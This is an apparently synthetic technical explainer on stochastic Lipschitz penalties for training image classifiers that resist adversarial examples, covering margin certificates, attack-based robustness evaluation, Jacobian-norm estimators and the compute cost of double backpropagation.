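# Stochastic Lipschitz Constraints for Training Neural Networks That Resist Small Input Changes

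## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz bounds and how robustness is measured

A stochastic Lipschitz constraint is a way of training a neural network so that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Training penalises steep slopes, where a slope is the rate at which one output changes as one element of the input changes. A network with a thousand outputs has too many slopes to compute at every training step, so the method picks one or a few outputs at random and penalises only their slopes. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) introduced it for image classifiers in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. Their penalty, the stochastic Lipschitz loss, is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output.

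### Small changes that flip a decision

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network label it "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

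Random noise harms a classifier much less than deliberate changes to the input do. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The damage depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size, and the defender has to assume that the attacker can find a harmful direction.

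How easily an attacker can find a small change that fools a network depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, so it can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker can only query the network, or build a substitute and look for changes that fool it and may also fool the target. Woods and colleagues tested against white-box attacks because these are the hardest to defend against.

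A norm measures the size of an input change δ, which is a list of n numbers, one for each input element. The L2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. Under the usual formal definition, given by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, z is an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x if the network's top class for z is wrong, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and z is itself a valid image. The norm and ε together make up the threat model, and a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies both.

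Robustness figures under L∞ and L2 limits are not comparable, because the two norms permit very different changes. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input elements per image. The usual L∞ limit is 8/255, which lets every element change by up to eight brightness steps. Changing every element by the full amount gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual L2 limit on the same images is 0.5, but an attacker can concentrate the entire change in a few pixels.

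### Logits, softmax and slopes

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits y₁, …, y_K into probabilities by taking e to the power of each and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend exponentially on the differences between logits, and only on those differences. In an example from Woods and colleagues with 1,000 classes, one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0, which gives the first class a probability of 95.7%. If that logit falls to 3.8 and another rises to 6.2, the first class's probability drops to 2.9% and the other's rises to 32.1%.

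To see how an imperceptible change can move a logit by six, take the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Ordinary training asks how the loss changes as the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary, and the gradient is the list of n slopes ∂y_i/∂x_j, one for each input element. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, delivers all n of them for one logit in a single backward pass. For a small change,

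Δy_i ≈ Σ_j (∂y_i/∂x_j) · Δx_j

and an attacker who picks the sign of every Δx_j to match its slope makes all the terms add up. Woods and colleagues measured an average absolute slope of 0.051 in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 150,528 input elements per image. Moving each element by 0.0033, less than one brightness step, could then shift a logit by about 150,528 × 0.051 × 0.0033 ≈ 25. For the true class and the attacker's target together the estimate is a ceiling of 50.7. Actual attacks of that average size moved the two logits by 26.1 in total, about half the ceiling and still far more than a softmax can absorb.

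Stacking the gradients of all the logits gives the input-output Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per input element. It has 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150 million for an ImageNet image. Two norms are commonly used in this field to measure its magnitude. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input change, measured in the L2 norm, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

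### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

The Jacobian describes a network at one input. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region: it is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs u and v in the region,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

where f(u) is the vector of logits. If the region is the entire input space, L is global; if it is a ball around one input, L is local. The two ideas connect through a theorem that Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, set out: L is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the region. A Jacobian computed at one point therefore gives only a lower bound on the local constant. The slopes may be gentle at a photograph and steep a short distance away.

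Global bounds are easy to compute but usually far too large. Each layer has its own Lipschitz bound, and multiplying these gives a bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for eight layers of AlexNet. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also warns that global bounds can be pessimistic for deep networks, and shows that a local bound is enough to exclude adversarial examples.

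What turns a Lipschitz constant into a guarantee is the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. Call it m. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that under L2 no change shorter than

m / (√2 · L)

can alter the decision. The argument takes two lines. A change δ moves the logit vector by a length of at most L‖δ‖. The gap between two logits shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and a movement of length d split in this way closes the gap by √2 · d, so the correct class stays ahead as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ < m.

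Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 gives a CIFAR-10 image a logit of 7 for the correct class and 4 for the runner-up. The margin is 3, so the certified radius is 3 / (1.414 × 5) ≈ 0.424. At that distance the logit vector can move by up to 5 × 0.424 = 2.12, just enough to bring both logits to 5.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 50, the radius would be 0.042.

Multiplying every logit by ten changes no decision, but it multiplies both the margin m and the slope bound L by ten. The radius stays the same because it depends on the ratio of m to L. A network can therefore reduce all its slopes by shrinking its logits towards zero without becoming more robust. For the same reason, if m is a gap between logits, L must be calculated for the logits rather than the softmax probabilities.

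*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the certificate for other norms, with the factor 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2. For L∞ the factor is 2, and L must also be measured in L∞. The certificate also works with a local constant, but *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) states that L must hold over the whole ball being certified. A larger ball may contain steeper slopes, so one has to search for the largest radius that satisfies the inequality with the value of L for that radius.

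Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how far the certified radius falls short of the smallest successful attack for a small network with ordinary training. Replacing their computed bound with the true global Lipschitz constant would have enlarged the certified radius about 40 times. Using the local constant instead would have added a further factor of only 1.13, and the smallest successful attack was another 1.82 times larger. These figures are estimates because they could only approximate the true constants from below, by searching for steep gradients. Still, most of the gap came from multiplying layer bounds together, and relatively little came from using Lipschitz constants.

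### A constraint in name, a penalty in fact

A hard constraint or a penalty can limit a network's Lipschitz constant. A hard constraint builds the limit into the network, for example by rescaling each layer's weights so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The product of the layer bounds then stays at or below 1, whatever weights training produces. A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's slopes. This discourages steep slopes but still allows them where they improve accuracy enough to outweigh the added loss.

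Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, describe a tradeoff between penalties and hard constraints. Penalties perform well in practice but "do not provably enforce the Lipschitz constraint globally". Hard constraints do enforce it, but they can limit which functions a network can represent. For example, a network built from norm-limited layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, cannot even represent the absolute value function.

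The stochastic Lipschitz loss is a penalty, despite the word "constraint" in the method's name. Woods and colleagues say that their form minimises slopes instead of setting an upper limit. They also tried a variant with a "dead zone", which penalises only slopes above a threshold, and likened it to a true Lipschitz constraint, but it still doesn't enforce the threshold as a limit. Training with the loss therefore doesn't provide a value of L for the certificate. Measuring the trained network's robustness requires attacking it or using a separate method to prove a bound.

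### Attacks as measuring instruments

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or at a random point within the allowed distance ε, computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input, and takes a step that raises the loss. Under L∞, the step moves every input element by a fixed amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If the result lies outside the allowed distance, the attack projects it back to the nearest permitted point. PGD-k repeats this process for k steps.

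In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based both their attack and their defence on PGD. The defence, adversarial training, is the main alternative to slope penalties. It runs the attack on each training batch and updates the weights using the altered images. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max_δ Loss(θ, x + δ), where δ ranges over all permitted changes.

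Their results also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. One CIFAR-10 network, with ε at 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, was 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. It was 64.2% when the seven-step attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network, a black-box setting.

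PGD can fail even with many steps. If a network's logits are very large, softmax gives the top class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where an attack using that loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change the network's predictions, made PGD work again. Under a fuller set of attacks, the network's robust accuracy was 40.22%.

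That fuller set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks:

- a PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the shortest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

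AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. On 49 published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. Adversarial training held up comparatively well, with the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues falling from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Robustness figures from before 2020, including those for the stochastic Lipschitz loss, predate AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and relies on it.

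A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the decision, is a lower bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. For one network trained on handwritten digits, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, Croce and Hein list a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, so the true value lies between them. For a network trained with only a slope penalty, the gap is usually wide or the lower bound is missing.

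### RMSE and the accuracy-robustness area

Woods and colleagues report attack sizes as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the L2 length of the change divided by √n, where n is the number of input elements. Whatever the resolution, the scale runs from 0 for an unaltered image to 1 for a black image turned entirely white. Multiplying the RMSE by √n gives the L2 length. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 elements, and √3,072 is 55.4, so an RMSE of 0.01 is an L2 length of about 0.55, and the usual L2 limit of 0.5 is an RMSE of 0.009. For ImageNet images with 150,528 elements, an RMSE of 0.01 is an L2 length of 3.9.

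The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, rather than using one fixed ε. It runs for 450 steps, lowering the probability of the correct class while the network is right and shrinking the change when the network is wrong. It keeps the smallest change that worked. The evaluation draws random images until the network has classified 1,000 correctly without attack, and records a change of size zero for each image the network misclassified without attack. The recorded sizes give a curve of accuracy against attack size. The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) is the area between that curve and the accuracy of a naive guesser, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

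Such curves tend to fall in a nearly straight line, so a triangle approximates the area:

ARA ≈ ½ · S · (A − N)

with A the clean accuracy, N the naive accuracy and S the RMSE at which the network does no better than guessing. An adversarially trained network whose results Mądry supplied privately had A = 0.909 and S ≈ 0.03. The formula gives ½ × 0.03 × 0.809 = 0.0121, against 0.0124 from the full curve. For one of Woods and colleagues' own networks, with A = 0.684 and S ≈ 0.07, it gives 0.0204 against 0.0197.

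Because ARA combines accuracy and reach in a single number, it can hide differences in either. Like robust accuracy, it depends on the attack. If the attack misses small changes that fool the network, the area comes out too large. ARA also counts survival of changes far beyond the usual limits, since an RMSE of 0.07 is an L2 length of 3.9 on CIFAR-10. Of the two networks above, the second has an ARA about 1.6 times as large, but its clean accuracy is 22.5 percentage points lower, and its robust accuracy overtakes the first's only at an RMSE of about 0.013. At the customary limit of 0.009, the adversarially trained network is still ahead, so ARA and robust accuracy rank the two networks in opposite orders.

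## The penalty and what one random draw estimates

In a softmax example with 1,000 classes from Woods and colleagues, lowering only the leading logit from 10 to 3.8 reduces that class's probability from 95.7% to 4.3%. The defender therefore needs to know how far a small change to the input can move a logit, and which property of the network determines this.

### From a rule about mean slopes to a training loss

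If the network is roughly linear near the input, the change in a logit y_i is at most N times the average of |Δx_j| · |∂y_i/∂x_j|, where N is the number of input elements. Woods and colleagues then replace the average of the product with the product of the averages:

average |Δy_i| ≲ N · average |Δx_j| · average |∂y_i/∂x_j|

They call the result a loose guideline because the last step isn't strictly valid. That step is exact if the attacker moves every input element by the same amount, as a typical L∞ attack does. An attacker who concentrates on the elements with the steepest slopes can move the logit further than the right-hand side allows. In the ImageNet network of Woods and colleagues, a ResNet-18, the steepest slope in each image averaged 3.9, about 76 times the mean absolute slope of 0.051.

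The guideline nevertheless held in the paper's check, where attacks moved the logits of the true and target classes by about half the predicted maximum. Those attacks continued until the wrong class led by 50 percentage points, which took an average change of 0.0033 per input element. The guideline can also be used in reverse to estimate how small the mean slope must be to rule out a successful attack. If the leading logit is 10 and its rival is 0, an attacker has to move each by 5 to make them equal. For the guideline to rule this out at the same attack size, the mean slope would have to be below 5 / (150,528 × 0.0033), or about 0.010, a fifth of the mean slope after ordinary training.

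Woods and colleagues therefore set out to reduce the slopes during training. For all 1,000 logits, this would take 1,000 additional gradient computations per training image, which they considered prohibitive. Their stochastic Lipschitz loss uses a random sample of the logits instead:

L_adv = ψ/(K·N) · Σ_k Σ_j |∂y_{v_k}/∂x_j|^z

- V is the number of logits, and v₁, …, v_K are K different logits picked at random, each with the same probability.
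- N is the number of input elements, and x_j is one of them.
- z is an exponent, normally 2.
- ψ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the classification loss.

Training minimises the classification loss plus L_adv. Dividing by K and N keeps the penalty on the same scale regardless of how many logits the program draws or how large the images are. If K equals V, the penalty is no longer random.

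The guideline concerns absolute slopes, whereas the usual penalty squares them. Squaring emphasises the steepest slopes, so one slope of 3.9 adds as much to the penalty as about 5,800 slopes of 0.051. The penalty still limits the mean absolute slope, which cannot exceed the square root of the mean squared slope. Squaring also suits L2 attacks, because in a linear network an input change of length ε can move a logit by at most ε times the length of the logit's gradient, and the sum over j in the formula is the square of that length. For a network with one linear layer, the slopes are the weights themselves, so the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights.

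### One row in place of the whole Jacobian

Let r_i be row i of the input-output Jacobian J, which is the gradient of logit i, and let ‖r_i‖² be the sum of its squared slopes. With z = 2, the loss adds up ‖r_i‖² for the K drawn rows and multiplies the total by ψ/(KN). Every row has a probability of K/V of being in the draw, so

E[L_adv] = ψ/(KN) · (K/V) · Σ_i ‖r_i‖² = ψ/(VN) · ‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The K cancels out. Drawing more rows makes the penalty less noisy, but leaves its average unchanged. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the weight updates are also correct on average. Training with one random row therefore pursues the same objective as training with the full Jacobian, only with more noise.

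A single draw gives a noisy estimate, as a small Jacobian with three logits and two inputs shows. If its rows are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their squared lengths are 9, 1 and 2, so the squared Frobenius norm is 12. Drawing one row at random and multiplying its squared length by 3 gives 27, 3 or 6. The mean of these values is 12, which matches the squared norm. Their squared errors are 225, 81 and 36, so the variance is 114 and the standard deviation is 10.7, almost as large as the squared norm.

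With two different rows per draw, the multiplier is 3/2 and the possible results are 15, 16.5 and 4.5. The mean is still 12, but the variance falls to 28.5. In general, drawing K different rows multiplies the variance of a one-row draw by (V − K)/(K(V − 1)), which is 1/4 in the example. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher (2013) proved this formula in *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators* for the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. It applies here because ‖J‖_F² is the trace of JJᵀ, the table of dot products between the rows of J. If the same row could be drawn twice, the factor would be 1/K, or 1/2 in the example.

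The estimate is correct on average only because the penalty is a plain sum over rows. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) instead penalise the square root of the summed squares in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. Random rows would give a biased estimate of that penalty. In the example, the square roots of 27, 3 and 6 average 3.13, but the true norm is √12, or 3.46.

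The factor ψ/(VN) also matters when comparing settings. The penalty is ψ times the average squared slope in the matrix, so for a fixed ψ, the weight on the squared norm shrinks as the matrix grows. With ψ at 220, that weight is 220/30,720, or about 0.007, for CIFAR-10 and about 0.0000015 for ImageNet, which has 150 million slopes per image.

### Mixing the rows instead of picking one

Drawing a single row was not a new idea in 2019. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already described it as "random one-hot projection", one of several slope penalties that they tested as a way to improve accuracy on clean images. They preferred a random projection, which mixes all the rows. The program picks a random weight v_i for every logit, adds up the weighted logits, and computes the gradient of this one number with respect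 to the input. Differentiation is linear, so the result is Σ v_i r_i, and it takes one backward pass, just as a single row does. Its squared length is

‖Σ_i v_i r_i‖² = Σ_i v_i² ‖r_i‖² + Σ_{i≠k} v_i v_k (r_i · r_k)

If every v_i² averages 1 and every product v_i v_k of two different weights averages 0, the expected value is ‖J‖_F². This is Varga and colleagues' proof written out, and it also covers the single-row draw, where one weight is √V and all the others are 0.

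The easiest projection to calculate by hand, known as the Hutchinson estimator, gives each row a random plus or minus sign. With all plus signs, the three rows of the example add up to (4, 2), which has a squared length of 20. The other combinations of signs give squared lengths of 16, 8 and 4. The mean is 12 and the variance is 40. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses Hutchinson's method to obtain the Frobenius norm of a Jacobian from vector products alone.

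Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, take the weights from a random direction, a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point anywhere in the space of the C logits (their C is the V above), and multiply the squared length of the result by C. They derive the variance of this estimate as

2C/(C+2) · Tr(JJᵀJJᵀ) − 2/(C+2) · ‖J‖_F⁴

The trace in the first term is the sum of the squares of all entries in JJᵀ. The diagonal entries 9, 1 and 2 contribute 86. The off-diagonal dot products are 0, 3 and 1, and each appears twice, so their squares add 20. The variance is therefore 1.2 × 106 − 0.4 × 144 = 69.6, well below the 114 from drawing a single row.

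The advantage depends on the matrix. If all three rows are (1, 0), multiplying any row's squared length by 3 gives exactly 3, the right answer. Drawing one row therefore has a variance of 0, while the random direction has a variance of 7.2. The table adds a third matrix, whose rows are at right angles to each other, and a fourth estimator, which draws each weight independently from a normal distribution.

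| Rows of the Jacobian | Squared norm | Variance: one row | Variance: random signs | Variance: random direction | Variance: normal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 12 | 114 | 40 | 69.6 | 212 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 12 | 7.2 | 18 |
| (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 11 | 128 | 0 | 51.2 | 166 |

The noise in a single-row draw comes from differences in length between the rows. Random signs include every row at full weight, so length differences add no noise, and the noise comes from the dot products between rows instead. *Estimating the Trace of the Matrix Inverse by Interpolating from the Diagonal* (2015) makes the same observation about traces and concludes that the better method depends on the matrix. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher found that for a 10,000-row matrix of ones, a single diagonal entry always gave the exact trace, while random signs and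 normal weights needed about 50 samples on average to come within 5%. For dense random matrices, they found that sampling diagonal entries took about twice as many samples as the other two methods.

With many classes, projection has a much lower worst-case variance than drawing a single row. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of their projection estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of its mean, where C is the number of classes. This factor is always less than 2. For a single-row draw, the factor can be as high as C − 1, which happens when only one logit has nonzero slopes. With ten classes, the two limits are 1.5 and 9. With 1,000 classes, they are 1.99 and 999, because in the single-row worst case 999 out of 1,000 draws would return zero and the remaining one would return 1,000 times the true value.

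The variance of the random-projection estimate is highest, though still low, when all rows of the Jacobian lie along one line, as the three identical rows do. Trained networks may come close to this case. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied data so sparse that a network can fit each training example independently of the rest. They proved that, under a limit on the size of the Jacobian and the offset, the classifier with the lowest loss has a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the training input, so they lie along one line. The variance of the single-row estimate then depends on how unequal the multiples are.

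Varga and colleagues found that drawing one row gave higher accuracy on clean images than their baselines, but lower accuracy than the projection. This doesn't settle which method gives more robustness. They also found no practical difference between normal weights and weights scaled to a fixed length, although the variances in the table differ by a factor of about three. Single rows have the advantage of working with any exponent z, because they contain the individual slopes. A projection mixes the slopes before squaring them, so it can estimate only a sum of squares.

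The constants in the published formulas are inconsistent, so anyone who reimplements the projection needs to check them. Hoffman and colleagues include the factor C in their exact formula and in their algorithm, but omit it from their equation for the estimate from several projections (equation 8). In the three-row example, that equation would give 4 on average instead of 12. At the same coefficient, the penalty would be ten times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet. Varga and colleagues likewise divide the weights by √V in one definition of their projection but not in another.

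### How much noise training tolerates

The 90% error is for a single estimate, but training averages the penalty over a batch of images. If each image has its own draw, the errors largely cancel. With 100 images that all have the Jacobian of the first example, the standard deviation of the average falls from 10.7 to 1.07, which is 9% of the true value. Hoffman and colleagues, whose algorithm picks a separate direction for every image, put the error of their estimate on the order of one over the square root of the product of the number of projections and the batch size. If the whole batch shared one drawn logit, a larger batch wouldn't reduce the error from the choice of logit.

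The random draws also average out over training, because each update moves the weights only slightly. Woods and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. With K = 1 and a separate draw for every image, each of the ten logits is drawn about 20 times per image. On ImageNet they trained for 65 epochs with 1,000 logits, so the penalty applies to at most 65 of the 1,000 rows for any one photograph. It can work there only if flattening a logit at one photograph also flattens it at others. This is plausible because all images share the same weights, but averaging doesn't guarantee it.

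Woods and colleagues tested the effect of K on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-44, a 44-layer network, and ψ = 220:

| K | Clean accuracy | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 85.0% | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 0.0084 |
| 8 | 84.8% | 0.0082 |

Woods and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.2 percentage points for accuracy and 0.0001 for the accuracy-robustness area (ARA), so the differences are close to what chance would produce. Drawing eight of the ten rows instead of one cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to a sixth. Removing most of the noise thus brought no measurable improvement, and they used K = 1 in all their later experiments, which also keeps the extra computation small.

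Hoffman and colleagues also found negligible differences in accuracy and in the final size of the Jacobian when they trained a small network on handwritten digits using one random projection, three projections or the exact Jacobian. They used batches of 100 and ran each version five times. Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 handwritten digits and reached an accuracy of 97.79% with one random projection and 97.76% with the full norm. The standard deviations were about 0.12 points over ten runs.

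All three comparisons used data with ten classes. Single-row draws can be far noisier with 1,000 classes. Woods and colleagues used one row in all their ImageNet experiments, so their results don't show whether more rows would have helped. With that many classes, a larger K or a random projection is worth trying.

### Why the network cannot simply shrink its logits

A network can lower the penalty without becoming more robust, since dividing all its logits by 10 divides the squared penalty by 100 but changes none of its decisions. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this scaling to turn any network into one with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same decisions, accuracy and robustness, by dividing its logits by its Lipschitz constant. On its own, the penalty is smallest for a network that ignores its input, and Walker and colleagues note that forcing Jacobians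 to zero severely degrades performance.

Rescaling leaves the ratio of margin to slope unchanged, and Jakubovitz and Giryes connect that ratio to the distance from an input to the boundary with another class. In a linear approximation of the network, this distance is

(difference between the two logits) / (length of the difference between their gradients)

They show that the nearest boundary is at least m / (√2 · ‖J‖_F) away, where m is the margin and J is the Jacobian. This bound has the same form as the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues, but it is an approximation rather than a guarantee because it uses the Jacobian at a single point instead of a Lipschitz constant.

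In the first example, suppose the first class is correct and its score is 3 higher than each of the others. Its gradient differs from that of the second class by (3, −1), a vector of length 3.16, so the boundary between them is 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95 away. The boundary with the third class is farther, at 1.34. The lower bound is 3 / (1.414 × 3.46) ≈ 0.61.

Training favours a better ratio of margin to slope because the penalty is not the only loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)), which grows as the margin shrinks. Let P be the slope penalty on that image. Multiplying the logits by s turns m into s·m and P into s²·P, so the ratio ρ = P/m² does not depend on the scale. The total loss is

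log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ · m²

Rescaling the logits changes m but not ρ. If ρ is 0.01, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.8, where the classification loss is 0.058 and the penalty is 0.079, for a total of 0.137. Shrinking the logits tenfold from there nearly eliminates the penalty but raises the classification loss to 0.562. If the network instead learns a function with half the slope for the same margin, ρ is divided by four, and readjusting the margin to 3.9 brings the total down to 0.058. Once the scale is right, only reducing ρ can lower the loss further, and in a linear approximation that moves the boundary away from the image.

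Without a penalty, the scale has no such optimum. Béthune and colleagues prove that as an unconstrained network's cross-entropy loss approaches zero on a training set with at least two classes, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. The penalty counteracts the classification loss by reducing the differences between logits. A larger ψ therefore favours smaller margins and less confident predictions, even when the network's decisions stay the same.

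The Jacobian norm therefore falls by more than robustness improves. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the average norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99%. Across their experiments, however, they report that the penalty can typically double the size of the smallest successful attack without much loss of accuracy. Smaller margins probably account for much of the difference between this gain and the thirtyfold reduction in the norm.

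Penalising the slopes of the probabilities instead of the logits would give the network another way to lower the penalty. It could move the logits far enough apart to saturate softmax, so that the probabilities hardly respond to the input even where the logits are steep. Varga and colleagues also point out that softmax weakens the gradients that training needs. In their test on 2,000 digits, a penalty on the probabilities reached 97.63% accuracy, slightly but significantly below the 97.79% reached with a penalty on the projected logits.

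One weakness of the Frobenius norm is that it counts slopes an attacker cannot use. If all three rows are (1, 0), any change to the input moves all logits by the same amount, so it cannot alter the decision, but the penalty is still positive. Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid this by penalising the differences between the gradients of every pair of classes. Adding the same function to all logits changes neither their penalty nor the cross-entropy loss. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) replaces the Frobenius norm with one that takes a maximum over the rows of the matrix instead of a sum, and reports better accuracy and robustness on two image datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

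A network trained with the stochastic Lipschitz loss can subtract the average of the logits from each logit, which removes the part of its slopes that has no effect on classification loss. In the first example, this reduces the squared norm from 12 to 5.33 without changing any difference between logits. The lower bound on the distance to the boundary rises from 0.61 to 0.92, close to the 0.95 that the linear approximation gives directly.

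## Computing the penalty in a training step, and what it costs

Each training step differentiates twice. The first differentiation, with respect to the input, gives the slopes used in the penalty. The second finds how those slopes change with the weights. Standard software automates both, so the code is short, but the second differentiation increases the time and memory each step needs.

### One training step

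With one drawn logit per image and squared slopes, a training step looks like this:

```
y = network(x)                      # forward pass on a batch of images
class_loss = average cross-entropy of y and the labels
v = one random class number for each image
s = sum over images i of y[i, v[i]]
g = gradient of s with respect to x # keep the graph of this step
penalty = psi * average of g squared over images and input elements
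total = class_loss + penalty
differentiate total with respect to the weights, then update them
```

During the forward pass, the software records every operation in a computation graph, which it later follows backwards to find derivatives. The program adds up the drawn logits of the whole batch and computes g, the gradient of the sum with respect to all the images. Each logit depends only on its own image, so each image's part of g is the gradient of its own drawn logit. One backward pass therefore computes the gradients for the whole batch, even though every image has its own draw.

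Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread over the batch, so a change to one image slightly affects the logits of the others, and g includes some of these cross-effects. To measure the slopes of a finished network, the program should use the fixed averages that the network uses outside training.

A random projection changes only the calculation of s and the scale of the penalty. Varga and colleagues print the full code for their version, which takes two statements in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library.

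The penalty adds no layers or weights, so the trained network takes no extra compute to run. Some other defences need more compute for each prediction. For example, Woods and colleagues estimate that randomised smoothing, which combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, takes about 100 evaluations per prediction.

### Differentiating a derivative

Double backpropagation means differentiating with respect to the weights a quantity that is itself a gradient with respect to the input. A network with a single hidden neuron shows what this involves. Let its output be y = w₂ · φ(w₁x + b), where φ is the activation function and b is the neuron's bias. The slope of the output is

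∂y/∂x = w₁ · w₂ · φ′(w₁x + b)

and the penalty P is the square of this slope, leaving out ψ. Its derivative with respect to the first weight is

∂P/∂w₁ = 2 · (∂y/∂x) · [w₂ · φ′ + w₁ · w₂ · x · φ″]

The φ′ term appears because w₁ is a factor of the slope, and the φ″ term because w₁ also shifts the point at which the software evaluates φ′. In a deep network, the software collects the φ′ terms by going back through the operations that produced the slope, and the φ″ terms by going back through the original forward pass.

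Drucker and LeCun, who introduced double backpropagation in 1991, had to work out the gradients by hand and could test the idea only on networks with two hidden layers, according to Varga and colleagues. Current libraries handle networks with hundreds of layers.

In ordinary training, the software stores each layer's values during the forward pass and can discard them as the backward pass uses them. With double backpropagation, it has to keep those values after the first backward pass and also store the gradients that this pass computes at every layer. This adds roughly one number for each stored value, so the memory for intermediate results about doubles, and fewer images fit in a batch. A full Jacobian would need far more memory, about 600 megabytes for one ImageNet photograph at four bytes per slope, compared with 0.6 megabytes for a single row.

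### Counting passes

A simple way to measure the computation in a training step is to count passes, where one pass goes through all the layers in either direction. Ordinary training takes two passes, one forward and one backward. One random draw adds a backward pass to compute the slopes and two more passes to differentiate the penalty, for a total of about five. If the program adds the two losses before differentiating, as in the code above, the software can merge two of the backward passes, which brings the total closer to four.

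PGD-k adversarial training runs a forward and a backward pass for each of the k attack steps, then one more of each to update the weights, for a total of 2(k + 1) passes, or 16 for the common seven-step attack. Penalizing the full Jacobian requires a separate gradient for every logit, or 1,000 per image on ImageNet, and the software must then differentiate each gradient again.

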